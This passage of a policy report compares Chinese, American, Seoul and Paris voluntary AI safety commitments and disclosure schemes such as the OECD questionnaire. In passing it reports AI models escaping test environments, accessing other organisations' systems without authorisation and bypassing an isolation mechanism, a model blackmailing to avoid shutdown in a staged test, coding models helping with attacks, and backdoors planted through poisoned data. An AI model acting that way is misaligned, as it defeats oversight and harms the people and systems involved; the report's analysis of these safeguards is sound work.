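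The summaries may be generic because CAICT removed details from the companies' answers, either to protect the companies or to offer lessons that others could copy. The companies may equally have submitted only generalities. Outsiders cannot tell which happened, so they cannot conclude from the summaries that the signatories do little, or distinguish a careful company from a careless one.

### What is missing

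The five kinds of content that CAICT names all concern a company's preparations. They don't include what its tests found, what went wrong after release, or whether it ever decided not to release a model. Concordia AI's description of the site doesn't mention such information either. Companies don't break their commitments by omitting it, because the commitments don't require them to publish it, but it would show whether the teams and procedures had any effect.

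Some of this information may go to the authorities instead. According to ChinAI's summary of an interview with Zhang Linghan, who directs an AI governance institute at China University of Political Science and Law, China's regulation of frontier AI does not require regular red-teaming. It depends mainly on ethical conduct by researchers and on timely reports to the government. CAICT has also built a database of AI vulnerabilities, with procedures for security firms and well-meaning hackers to report the flaws they find. So a signatory could report its problems diligently without the public learning about them.

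CAICT publishes test results, but separately from the commitments. In July 2025, the month the disclosure site opened, CAICT released ratings of 15 open-source coding models. Nine came from Alibaba, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek, all three of which are signatories. CAICT rated the risk as controllable for one model, low for three, medium for nine and high for two.

The full results followed in November 2025, and Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* summarises them. People without expertise could get a model to write working attack code in 32.7 percent of attempts, and 9.5 percent of the outputs could cause real harm without changes. The models refused fewer than 40 percent of requests that testers disguised with more advanced techniques. They resisted 53.7 percent of requests to rewrite existing code for malicious purposes.

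These figures are far more informative than a statement that signatories have red-team methods. They show that coding models from three signatories often helped would-be attackers after release, whatever testing came before. They do not show that any of the three broke its promise, because the companies committed to testing their models, not to reaching a particular score. ChinAI also notes that CAICT anonymises most of its reported results, which makes it hard to hold the developer of a weak model responsible.

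CAICT has sometimes been more open. With Ant Group, it tested R1, a DeepSeek model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Both companies are signatories. CAICT named the model and reported finding sensitive content in 6 percent of the reasoning. If the disclosure site included such results, outsiders could follow a company's progress from one model to the next.

### Testing and verification since 2025

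CAICT intended the website as a first step. In its July 2025 notice, it said it would work with the signatories to put the Framework into practice through further disclosure, testing and verification. It did not say who would do the testing, what they would test, or by when.

Half a year later, verification was still only a plan. In its January 2026 report, CAICT cited the same round of disclosures, with no newer figures, and wrote that the industry could "in future" carry out tests through voluntary commitments, controlled trials or work with third parties. It said such tests would help ensure that companies' disclosures were true and that their measures worked. It pointed to Singapore's AI Verify Foundation, which had brought together companies from several countries, had their systems tested and reviewed under a common framework, and published a report on the lessons.

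The same report suggests why progress has been slow. CAICT observed that the industry had not agreed on test methods, dataset standards or measures of safety, which made results from different institutions hard to compare. Companies also differed widely in their ability to test their own models. A checker could therefore confirm that a company runs red-team tests but would struggle to establish whether the tests were any good. CAICT is leading work on an industry standard for managing AI risk, with specific requirements for a company's organisation and procedures. Checkers might one day be able to measure disclosures against that standard.

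CAICT announced a new set of safety assessments in 2026. It invited companies to register their models for tests in June and July, after which it would issue certificates and publicise the results. ChinAI's account of the announcement does not connect these assessments with the commitments. Even if CAICT made the connection, the assessments would be an imperfect check, because a company that expects a poor result need not register, and a good result would show that a product performed well in CAICT's tests, not that the company has the safety team or emergency plan it described.

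AIIA's work on OpenClaw, an AI agent that prompted several Chinese bodies to issue security guidance in 2026, comes closer to what CAICT had promised. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reports that the alliance focused on cloud providers, collecting their best practices and running security tests. This combined disclosure with testing, but only for the security of one kind of software, not for the commitments as a whole. Thirteen companies had earlier signed a separate set of AIIA commitments on agent safety.

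CnAISDA, under whose name the Framework appeared, organised a private discussion of evaluation and standards for frontier AI and critical infrastructure at the Shanghai conference on 18 July 2026, according to Tsinghua AIIG's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026). Such a discussion may help experts agree on methods, but it does not verify what companies have disclosed.

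There is no clear sign of a second disclosure round either. Concordia AI's newsletter had no headline about one from May to October 2026, although it had headlines about a new safety department at ByteDance and the staged release of Zhipu's GLM-5.3 model. This is weak evidence, because CAICT could have added entries to the website without attracting notice. But if named companies had reported what they had changed since 2025, the round would have gone considerably further than the first, and a newsletter on AI safety in China would probably have given it a headline.

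## How do the Chinese promises compare with those made in Seoul, Washington and Paris?

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, to which CAICT referred the Chinese signatories, bars OpenAI from deploying a model above a certain level of risk. The signatories' own commitments contain no such rule. In Seoul in May 2024, companies promised to set and publish such rules for themselves. Few other joint commitments go as far. The promises American companies made to the White House in 2023 and 2026 do not oblige them to hold back a dangerous model, and the Paris Call of November 2026 sets no common risk limits. The Chinese text is therefore not unusual in what it omits, and in a few areas it is stricter than the others.

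### The White House commitments of 2023

The Biden administration obtained its first promises in July 2023 from Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Inflection. Ee and O'Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, thought the announcement notable for explicitly targeting frontier models. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability joined in September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

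The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* contains eight promises, the first of which is red-teaming by both insiders and outsiders. Testers must pay significant attention, where relevant, to whether a model makes it easier to obtain biological, chemical or radiological weapons, helps people find and exploit software flaws, can control physical systems, or can copy itself. The same requirement covers bias and discrimination. A Chinese signatory could keep its promise to red-team without examining any of these dangers.

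The 2023 text is also firmer about publication. For each significant new release, a company must publish a report covering its safety evaluations, the model's significant limitations, its effects on fairness and bias, and the results of adversarial testing. The company may withhold evaluations of dangerous capabilities if publishing them would be irresponsible. Even so, outsiders should learn something about how the model performed, whereas the Chinese companies promised to disclose safety measures and limitations but not test results.

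The other six promises are to:

- work towards sharing information with other companies and governments about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards;
- protect the weights of unreleased models from theft;
- reward outsiders who report flaws;
- help users recognise AI-generated audio and images;
- give priority to research on societal risks;
- build systems that help with problems such as climate change and cancer.

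Where the promises mention particular models, they apply only to generative models that are more powerful overall than the company's best model at the time. A company could therefore release a weaker model, or a minor update, without any of this testing. The companies intended the promises to last only until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force.

The largest omission is a rule for what the company must do after a bad result. The reports must include tests of whether a model is fit to deploy, but the company does not promise to withhold one that fails.

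### The Seoul commitments of May 2024

The Seoul text contains that rule. Its 16 original signatories included Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, xAI, Mistral AI of France, Naver of South Korea, G42 of Abu Dhabi and Zhipu of China. MLex (2025) reported that the British government added Nvidia, the American start-up Magic AI and two Chinese companies, MiniMax and 01.AI, in February 2025. That brought the total to 20.

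Each company promises to set a risk threshold, the point at which a severe risk from one of its models would become intolerable. It also promises to assess its models against the threshold, take measures to keep the risk below it, and publish a safety framework that explains how it assesses risks and when it might not deploy a model. If no available measure keeps the risk below the threshold, the company promises to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all".

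Suppose a company sets its threshold at a model that gives an untrained person substantial help in making a dangerous pathogen. Tests show that a new model can give that much help. The company trains the model to refuse such requests, adds a filter, and tests again. If an untrained person then gets no real help, the company may release the model, even though the knowledge is still in it. If people can still get around the safeguards, the company must hold the model back. The promise concerns the risk that remains after safeguards, which is harder to measure than what a model can do without them.

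The mechanism has weaknesses. The company sets its own threshold and could set it so high that no model ever reaches it. It also judges whether its own safeguards are good enough, when it may be eager to release the model. The text leaves "severe" largely open because, unlike the White House text of 2023, it does not list particular weapons or kinds of attack. But once a company has published its threshold, outsiders can object that it is too high, compare it with a competitor's, or point out that a released model seems to exceed it.

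The first Chinese clause does not require signatories to publish their risk baselines or to halt when a model fails to meet them, though the baselines superficially resemble those in the Seoul commitments. A Chinese signatory could set a strict baseline and release a model it knew had failed to meet it, without breaking its promise or telling anyone. Doing the same would clearly breach the Seoul commitments.

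Besides thresholds, the Seoul text repeats most of the previous year's White House list, including external red-teaming, information sharing and the security of model weights. It contains no penalty for a company that breaks its commitments.

### The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and representatives of six American companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, also titled the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. Amazon and Microsoft, which had both made the 2023 commitments, did not sign. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*), so the accord is not limited to machines that outperform people.

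Trump published the official text on his social network, Truth Social. It is one page long, plus a page of signatures. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes most of the central passage, which describes "four layers of controls and audits" for companies that train and deploy frontier models.

The first layer is the company's own controls. These controls monitor what its models can do and whether the models behave as intended, during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They must also ensure that models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways. In the second layer, an internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems. In the third layer, an independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment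 of the controls. Finally, an independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from everyone below it and makes sure that problems are fixed.

The passage on hacking reflects that summer's events. Mascellino (2026) connects it, in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, with disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI that their models had reached beyond their test environments. In Anthropic's four cases, Claude models had accessed other organisations' systems without authorisation. The leading companies already had controls against such behaviour, as Deutscher (2026) points out in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, but the controls did not always work. In August, OpenAI disclosed that the model behind a breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, had bypassed an internal mechanism meant to isolate it from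 the web. The second and third layers are a sensible response because they are meant to establish whether a control works, not just whether the company has one.

The auditor assesses only whether the controls operate "as intended", and the company decides what is intended. If a company designs its monitoring to catch only the crudest requests for help with a weapon, an auditor could truthfully report that the monitoring works. The four layers include no risk threshold that an auditor could use to judge the model itself. They also don't specify an audit standard, although the companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices. Deutscher mentions one existing candidate, a framework for AI safety audits that the start-up AIUC released in 2025 with input from several prominent AI companies.

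None of the four layers requires a company to publish anything. The auditor's findings go to the board committee, so the public may never learn that an auditor found a serious fault. In this respect the accord is weaker than the 2023 commitments and the Chinese text, which at least requires companies to disclose their safety measures.

The duty to fix problems is the closest the accord comes to a promise to halt. It has no deadline, and a company can apparently keep training or selling the model while it fixes them. Some of the signatories might have accepted more. Free Press Journal reports that the meeting followed suggestions from technology executives to slow frontier development or risk losing control of it. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes Amodei as the industry's most prominent advocate of slowing down. He signed the accord but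 told reporters it was only "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it carries no stated penalty. China National Radio, citing American media, told its Chinese readers that the accord provides for no government enforcement or punishment if a company breaks it. Congress could make the accord enforceable by law. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to 'self-police' AI development* reports that the Speaker of the House of Representatives, Mike Johnson, also attended the meeting. According to Mascellino, the text allows that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into laws or regulations, but this does not commit anyone to passing them.

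The accord resembles the Chinese commitments more than the Seoul ones because it is mainly about how a company organises itself. Its internal team is similar to the specialised safety team in the first Chinese clause. The main difference is that the accord's team would have backing from people above it: an auditor who could confirm its complaints and directors whose job was to hear them.

The two texts also address different security risks. The Chinese clause on infrastructure is meant to protect AI systems from attackers, while the American passage on hacking is meant to protect other systems from AI. The 2024 Commitments come closest to the American concern when they promise to study "uncontrollable elements" in agents and robots, though this promise covers only research, not prevention.

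### The Paris Call of November 2026

Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. According to The Next Web's article that month, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, the signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and agree to share alerts about serious incidents. The call contains no deadlines or common risk limits. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

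The promise of alerts is the most useful addition, because a fault in one company's model may well exist in another's, and the Chinese duty to report vulnerabilities does not require companies to alert one another. The promise of outside testing is much weaker. A company that did not want outsiders to test a model could say that testing was inappropriate in that case or, because the promise has no deadline, that it had not yet arranged it.

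### The five texts side by side

The Chinese column describes the 2024 Commitments. The 2025 Framework adds a duty to prevent misuse in undefined "high-risk scenarios" but leaves the other entries much the same. "Unconfirmed" means that the Paris Call may or may not contain such a provision.

| | White House, 2023 | Seoul, May 2024 | China, December 2024 | White House, September 2026 | Paris, November 2026 |
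|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangers named | Biological, chemical and radiological weapons; cyberattacks; control of physical systems; self-copying; bias | Severe risks, not listed one by one | Data poisoning, security flaws, bias, "uncontrollable elements" | Cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats; models that hack in unintended ways | Unconfirmed |
| Thresholds | None | Each company sets its own for severe risks | Each company sets a "realistic" risk baseline | None in the four layers | No common limits |
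| Promise to halt | None | Yes, if the company cannot keep risk below the threshold | None | None, but companies must fix problems | Unconfirmed |
| Duty to publish | Safety evaluations, limitations and results of adversarial tests | A safety framework | Safety measures, and what models can and cannot do | None in the four layers | Unconfirmed |
| Outside testing | External red-teaming | External red-teaming | Optional | An independent auditor or evaluator assesses the controls | "Where appropriate" |
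| Incident sharing | Companies work towards sharing information on risks and attempts to evade safeguards | Companies work towards sharing information | Companies report vulnerabilities to an unspecified recipient | Regular meetings on standards, with no stated duty to share incidents | Alerts about serious incidents |
| Consequence of breach | None stated | None stated | None stated | None stated | Unconfirmed |

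A company can be bound by several of these texts at once. OpenAI, for instance, has signed all four Western texts, so its promises include everything in them. What it promised in Seoul about thresholds still applies, even though the White House accord doesn't mention them. Most Chinese signatories have signed only one of the texts.

### Where the Chinese text requires more

Singer finds the Chinese text more comprehensive than the Seoul one on the security of data and infrastructure. The White House commitments of 2023 concentrate on the weights of unreleased models, which companies must store securely and keep from staff who don't need them. The Chinese clauses cover much more, including training data, users' files and the systems on which the models run.

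Much of this is ordinary information security, but some of it is also relevant to severe risks. An attacker who corrupts a model's training data might plant behaviour that stays hidden until a particular phrase triggers it. A company with excellent thresholds could still release such a model, because its tests might never include the phrase. The four layers of the 2026 accord do not mention training data, so a company would have to decide whether its controls should cover it.

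The Chinese text also requires companies to take "appropriate" safety measures for open-source releases. The American text of 2023 protects model weights only until release, which is of no use once anyone can download them. The Chinese wording is vague, but it at least calls for measures specific to open-source releases.

The Chinese commitment to test is also wider. It applies to every model and every update, whereas the 2023 White House text covers only major releases that surpass the company's previous best. The wider commitment could easily produce weaker tests, because a company that must red-team every minor update has an incentive to make red-teaming quick and cheap. The American companies promised to test fewer models, but to look for specified dangers and bring in outsiders.

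Some gaps in the Chinese text matter less than they appear to in the table, because China's registration rules already require tests for content and discrimination. Those tests do not make up for the lack of thresholds, because they do not establish when a model has become too dangerous to build.

### The companies that signed both the Chinese and the Seoul texts

Three Chinese companies, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI, have made both sets of promises. Zhipu signed in Seoul in May 2024 and signed the Chinese text that December. The other two signed the Chinese text first and had joined the Seoul list by 7 February 2025, a few days before the Paris summit. Singer's article of 28 January mentions only Zhipu, while Concordia AI, covering the period up to March, counted three.

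All three began as start-ups. The largest Chinese signatories, including Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent, are not among them, and neither is DeepSeek. The organisers of the Seoul commitments approached several Chinese companies before the summit. Singer did not think their absence necessarily showed a lack of interest. MLex lists Alibaba and Tencent among the backers of Zhipu and MiniMax, which both signed.

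Three of the 22 companies that signed AIIA's Chinese commitments, including Zhipu, also signed the Seoul text. Under the Seoul text, Zhipu has promised to set risk thresholds, publish them, and hold back any model that exceeds them, which is the largest omission from the Chinese text. The Chinese text commits Zhipu to duties on data and penetration testing that the Seoul text covers in less detail. The other 19 Chinese signatories have made no joint promise to stop at any level of risk.

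### Have the promises converged?

Singer argued in January 2025 that leading developers in China and the West had quietly reached a consensus on the need for safeguards. He relied mostly on the wording of the Chinese and Seoul texts. In both, companies promise to red-team their models, be open about their models' capabilities and limits, build an organisation responsible for safety, support research into the risks, and use advanced models on global problems. Some of the language is identical, so Singer had good reason to believe that the Seoul text directly inspired the Chinese one.

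Concordia AI also saw similarities, particularly in transparency and safety research, but observed that the Seoul commitments put more emphasis on defining critical risk thresholds. Singer likewise describes red lines as the fundamental focus of the Seoul text and notes that the Chinese text has a different one. If he and Concordia AI disagree, it is about how much this difference matters.

Nearly all the similarities between the Chinese and Seoul commitments are older than Seoul. Red-teaming, public reports on a model's capabilities and limitations, safety research and work on society's greatest challenges were all in the White House text, which American companies agreed to in 2023, 17 months before the Chinese companies made their promises. The Seoul commitments added a risk threshold and a promise to halt, which were their most demanding part, and the Chinese text leaves out both.

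Singer's best evidence also suggests that the Chinese drafters left out thresholds deliberately. If they worked from the Seoul text, they must have read its passages on thresholds and decided against them. Singer's explanation, that red lines seemed too restrictive while the government was promoting AI, is consistent with this. Another possible explanation is that CAICT wanted a text that many kinds of company could sign, and a threshold for catastrophic risk would have meant little to a maker of specialised software. But Samsung accepted such a threshold in Seoul, so the variety of signatories cannot be the whole explanation.

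Later events only modestly support Singer's argument. He hoped that more Chinese companies would sign the Seoul commitments around the Paris summit, and two did within ten days of his article, though they were not the largest developers. When CAICT and its partners revised the Chinese text in July 2025, they added provisions on misuse and international cooperation but again included no threshold. By then they had more than a year of experience with the Seoul text, and the revision was a natural opportunity to borrow from it.

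Like the Chinese text, the White House accord of 2026 calls for internal controls and responsible teams but has no thresholds. However, all six companies that signed the accord are also on the Seoul list, so they had already promised to set thresholds. The two texts alone therefore make the Chinese and American positions look closer than they are, and the missing thresholds matter much more in the Chinese text.

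Chinese companies may still adopt thresholds individually. DeepSeek's December 2026 policy, which includes red lines, is closer to the Seoul mechanism than to anything in the commitments DeepSeek signed through AIIA. This is some evidence that companies' practices are converging, but DeepSeek wrote the policy itself and can presumably change it without breaking a promise to anyone else.

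## Who else publishes safety disclosures company by company?

DeepSeek's December 2026 policy describes the practices of an identifiable company, but the published accounts of AIIA's disclosure website don't match any practice to a company. The nearest foreign counterpart to that website belongs to the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The OECD also asks companies how they carry out a voluntary text, but it publishes each company's full answers under its name.

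### The OECD's questionnaire

The G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, adopted the voluntary Hiroshima code of conduct in 2023. The code encourages developers of advanced AI to take 11 actions, such as reducing risks, reporting publicly and helping people recognise AI-generated content. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) traces the OECD's questionnaire to March 2024, when the G7 promised to monitor how companies apply the code. (HAIP stands for Hiroshima AI Process.) The OECD tested a draft that summer and launched the questionnaire in February 2025.

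The first version, the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, has 39 questions, most of them open-ended. Some require specific details, such as how a company limits access to unreleased model weights, how often it reviews its security measures, and whether it has a programme for detecting insider threats. No question directly asks at what level of risk a company would stop, but OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) includes an answer from its Preparedness Framework. Besides limiting deployment, that framework requires OpenAI to have sufficient safeguards before further developing a model with "Critical" capability.

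In May 2026 the OECD launched version 2.0, which is simpler for small companies, separates model developers from companies that only use AI, and covers agents. Several questions now combine tick boxes with written answers, according to the OECD's *Inside AI risk management*. The boxes make it possible to count how many companies report a practice, but they also make it easier to claim one, so the written answers still matter.

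### Who has answered

The OECD's public list shows 25 reports published in 2025, 31 on 2 October 2026, and four more by 19 November. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Cohere took part in the latest round. Google reported in 2025 and is probably the unnamed American entry in 2026. Meta and xAI appear in neither year. Many of the other participants use AI but don't develop frontier models. They include RATP, which runs the Paris metro, and a preparatory school in South Korea.

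Government promotion seems to affect who takes part. No French organisation reported in 2025, but nine did in the round published in October 2026, after France took over the G7 presidency and the OECD launched the new version in Paris. To report, companies must be based in a country that belongs to the OECD or its AI partnership, or that adheres to its recommendation on AI. China is not an OECD member, and no Chinese company has reported.

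Because the OECD names companies, outsiders can also see which ones have not yet done what they pledged. The OECD (2026) listed about 55 organisations that had pledged to use the new version. At least 20 of them had reported by 19 November, but Amazon, SoftBank and Mistral AI had not. They may still do so, since the OECD accepts reports at any time and will include those it receives by 15 January 2027 in its next analysis. Amazon is already late, however, because the OECD requires a report at least every 12 months and Amazon's last one appeared on 31 October 2025.

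### What the OECD checks

According to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OECD staff check that a company is based in an eligible country, has answered every question, and has provided working links. They do not check whether the answers are true. Companies attest to that themselves, although the OECD may ask them for unpublished evidence.

The OECD may also remove a company from its page of recognised participants if it finds that the company gave false information or acted inconsistently with its report. But OECD staff don't examine the substance of the reports, so they would probably learn of a false answer only from a journalist, a researcher or an employee. Penalising a company for a false answer in a pooled summary would be harder, because nobody can tell which company gave it.

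### What reviewers found in the answers

Bogen and colleagues examined the 24 reports available by late November 2025, collected 110 survey responses, and interviewed people who had helped design or use the framework. They found most answers in the reports high-level and hard to verify. Companies described red-teaming programmes but rarely gave error rates or test scores, and most did not clearly separate what they were doing from what they planned to do. This was partly because the framework's questionnaire often asked whether a company did something without asking how.

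The reports were also hard to compare. Thirteen organisations described practices across the whole company, one concentrated on particular models, and ten mixed the two. Bogen and colleagues list report lengths of 10 pages for Anthropic, 30 for OpenAI and 60 for Microsoft. Some developers under intense public scrutiny gave less detail because they referred readers to documents they had published elsewhere, so a short report doesn't necessarily mean that a company does little.

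The OECD (2025) read nearly the same reports more favourably, concluding that leading developers were taking significant steps to make their systems more robust and secure. But its staff had not verified the companies' answers, so the reports show only that companies say they are taking these steps.

Scoring the reports would give companies more reason to avoid vague answers. Researchers at the University of Tokyo proposed a scoring or ranking system and interviewed 11 participating organisations, but Bogen and colleagues report that the study met with objections to the idea. Companies may be reluctant to support closer comparison if it would expose gaps in their practices.

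The latest round already allows some comparison. According to the OECD's *Governing agentic AI*, 26 of the 31 organisations build or deploy AI agents. Of these, 20 report specific practices for identifying agents' risks, but only eight describe assessing the whole system, including the tools an agent can use and the data it can reach. One of the eight is a business with fewer than ten employees, so a lack of resources does not fully explain why the others don't. AIIA's pooled summaries cannot show differences like these.

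Many companies could give fuller answers with little extra work. The OECD's *Bridging frameworks* reports that the French research centre CeSIA found 80 percent of the questions in version 2.0 to be on topics that European Union AI rules also cover. Of those questions, 58 percent align strongly or partly with the rules. A company that has gathered evidence for European regulators can therefore reuse much of it.

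### The Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum is closer to AIIA in form because it is a membership body for AI companies. CAICT names Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI as its founders, and Meta is also a member. The members have built a shared library of technical evaluations and benchmarks for frontier models. They have also worked on a procedure for disclosing vulnerabilities and dangerous capabilities, and they exchange examples from their red-teaming. CAICT calls this exchange "semi-public".

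Nothing in CAICT's account suggests that the Forum reports on individual members. Readers can learn from its joint publications what leading companies regard as good practice, but not whether any particular member follows it.

The Forum's members have also signed an agreement to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and worrying capabilities. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, says in *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) that it is unclear how members carry out or use the agreement. The institute also found no framework at Meta for reporting serious incidents. Meta published quarterly reports about its social platforms, but the institute found none about its frontier models. Meta may be telling other members about problems through the Forum, but the public has no way of knowing.

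### Japan, South Korea and India

Japanese companies have readily answered the OECD's questionnaire, filing nine of the 25 reports in 2025 and seven of the 31 published in October 2026. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications promotes the framework and describes the internal benefits that participants have reported. But the companies report individually to the OECD, not through a Japanese alliance.

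Infosys is the only organization from India that has reported to the OECD. In South Korea, the school and a company called By My Side Labs have reported, but Samsung and Naver, which both signed the Seoul commitments, have not.

None of these sources describes an industry body in Japan, South Korea or India that publishes its members' safety practices as AIIA does. CAICT's survey of industry organisations doesn't mention one either, though it covers examples from the United States and Singapore. These omissions are weak evidence that none exists, because a national association could publish such information in its own language without foreign reviewers noticing.

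The pilot by Singapore's AI Verify Foundation tests companies' systems instead of asking companies to describe their practices, so it is not a close equivalent.

### Outside graders

Some outside organisations compile their own company-by-company accounts. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) grades companies from A+ to F. It includes a company survey with 34 questions, including 16 on whistleblowing and six on external safety tests before release. Partnership on AI, another non-profit, reviewed more than 150 documents to assess how 13 developers report on the effects of their models after release, according to AIhub's *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026).

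Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* is more detailed. The Stanford researchers score a developer item by item and quote the text behind each score. For example, Anthropic received a point for explaining how it acquires training data, because the document it published with its Claude 4 models lists the sources in general terms.

Graders can mark a company down for not disclosing information, but they still depend largely on what companies choose to publish or tell them. A high transparency score shows that a company has explained itself, but it doesn't show that the company's models are safe.

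### What developers publish themselves

Developers themselves publish much of the detail. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Many developers also publish a report on each major model, often called a system card, with results from the tests they ran before release. Some now also publish risk reports, which assess the dangers that remain once their safeguards are in place.

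These documents can show that a test affected a company's decision. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

Developers sometimes disclose failures too. Anthropic disclosed in a risk report that contractors had used its models with the bioweapon filters switched off, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. About 50,000 people had this access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. A setting meant only for internal use had disabled both the filters and the logging, so nobody reviewed suspicious conversations at the time. The contractors had been vetted by outside vendors, many of which had weak screening. Anthropic wrote that before April 2026 someone intent on misuse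 could probably have got a job with one of these vendors.

Anthropic had filters against biological weapons throughout this period, but they were not working for these 50,000 people. An alliance's summary could truthfully have listed the filters among its members' practices without mentioning this gap. The risk report describes the gap's size, its cause and the weakness in vetting that made it more dangerous.

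Anthropic still decided what to include, and outsiders can test only some of its claims, as the evaluation group METR tried to do in a review published in October 2026. A developer can also rewrite its own rules. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* describes flexibility as the basic design principle of the company's 2026 safety framework. An alliance could hold its members to a common text that no single company can change, although AIIA's text doesn't require disclosures as detailed as Anthropic's.

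### How three channels describe red-teaming

The OECD's first questionnaire asked companies how they test a model, for example by red-teaming, to decide whether it is fit to move beyond development. The second of the Chinese commitments covers similar testing, so comparing the answers shows how much a reader can learn from each source.

CAICT's report gives only the heading "red-team testing methods" for the material on AIIA's website. Readers can infer that at least one of the 18 companies described such methods, but can't tell which company, which model it tested or which dangers it tested for.

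OpenAI gave the OECD a much fuller answer in April 2025. Before releasing GPT-4o, it worked with more than 100 outside testers from 29 countries, who together spoke 45 languages and had access to successive versions of the model for several months. OpenAI also named outside organisations that had tested its models, including METR, Apollo Research, and the American and British AI safety institutes. Those organisations could contradict OpenAI if its description were false. But OpenAI did not include what the testers found or whether it changed the model as a result, and instead referred readers to its system cards.

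Anthropic answered the same question in one sentence. Its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) refers the reader to a section of the company's Transparency Hub, a website about its voluntary commitments. One version of the hub is also quite general, stating that Anthropic "may employ" several techniques, including internal and external red-teaming to look for deception and for ways around a model's safeguards. Anthropic updated the hub in July 2026, so a reader who follows the reference today may find something different from what Anthropic was describing in April 2025. Bogen and colleagues warned about this problem with links in general.

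Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, a model released in May 2025, reveals far more. It describes a staged scenario in which the model, facing shutdown, resorted to blackmail in 84 percent of runs. CAICT's report cites this figure as evidence that advanced models may deceive and coerce people. CAICT could cite it because Anthropic had reported an embarrassing result for a named model on a particular test.

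A high rate of blackmail in an artificial scenario that Anthropic designed is a poor guide to how often Claude Opus 4 would do the same in ordinary use, so the card does not show whether the model was safe to release. But critics can dispute the scenario, other researchers can try a similar one, and Anthropic can rerun it on later models to see whether the rate falls.

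## How well have companies kept comparable promises?

Outside China, companies have kept their voluntary AI promises unevenly. Four researchers from Brown, Harvard and Stanford scored 16 companies on the 2023 White House commitments in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, the first comprehensive attempt to measure companies' record on them. Fifteen of the companies signed in 2023, and Apple joined in July 2024. All 16 have told the public what their models can do, which also helps sell the models. But 11 earned no points for showing that they protect their models from theft.

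### The White House commitments, scored

The researchers turned excerpts from the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions. The promise on red-teaming, for instance, became three questions: whether a company tests its models internally, whether it has outsiders test them, and whether the tests cover all the risks listed in the White House text. A company earned a point only if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the excerpt required, so news reports and leaks did not count.

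Two researchers, working separately from the same documents, scored every company on every question. They agreed on 363 of the 480 pairs of scores, or about 76 percent, and the whole team discussed the rest. Ambiguous wording in the commitments was a core source of the disagreement, so a company can sincerely believe it has kept a promise that others think it has broken.

The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic (80), Google (77) and Microsoft (73). Apple came last with 13 percent, though it had signed less than six months before the cut-off.

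Companies did worst on the security of model weights, averaging 17 percent. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft scored highest, at 67 percent each, and only Anthropic indicated that it had a programme for detecting insider threats. Secrecy may explain some of the zeros, because a detailed account of a company's defences could help a thief. The second-lowest average the researchers highlight was 34 percent, for rewarding outsiders who report flaws. Eight companies scored zero there, which secrecy cannot easily explain, because a reward scheme is of little use if outsiders don't know about it.

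Even fewer companies earned the point on some individual questions. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that their red-teaming covered all the listed risks. Only Google and Inflection earned the point for empowering their trust and safety teams, which required identifying the team and showing that it had adequate resources or authority. Despite its high total, OpenAI did not earn the point for reporting its model's limitations, which the Chinese signatories have also promised to do.

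A high score can be misleading too. The average for watermarking and similar ways of tracing AI-generated content was 92 percent, but half of the companies made no models that produce audio or images, so they had nothing to trace. The other half still averaged 84 percent. The researchers also gave credit for a constructive step even when a company's other conduct conflicted with the same goal. Meta, for example, earned a point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

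### What public evidence leaves out

The 53 percent average reflects the public evidence that companies kept their promises, not the share of promises they kept. A zero means only that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, and most of the commitments did not require companies to publish any. A company with excellent but secret security would score the same as one with no security.

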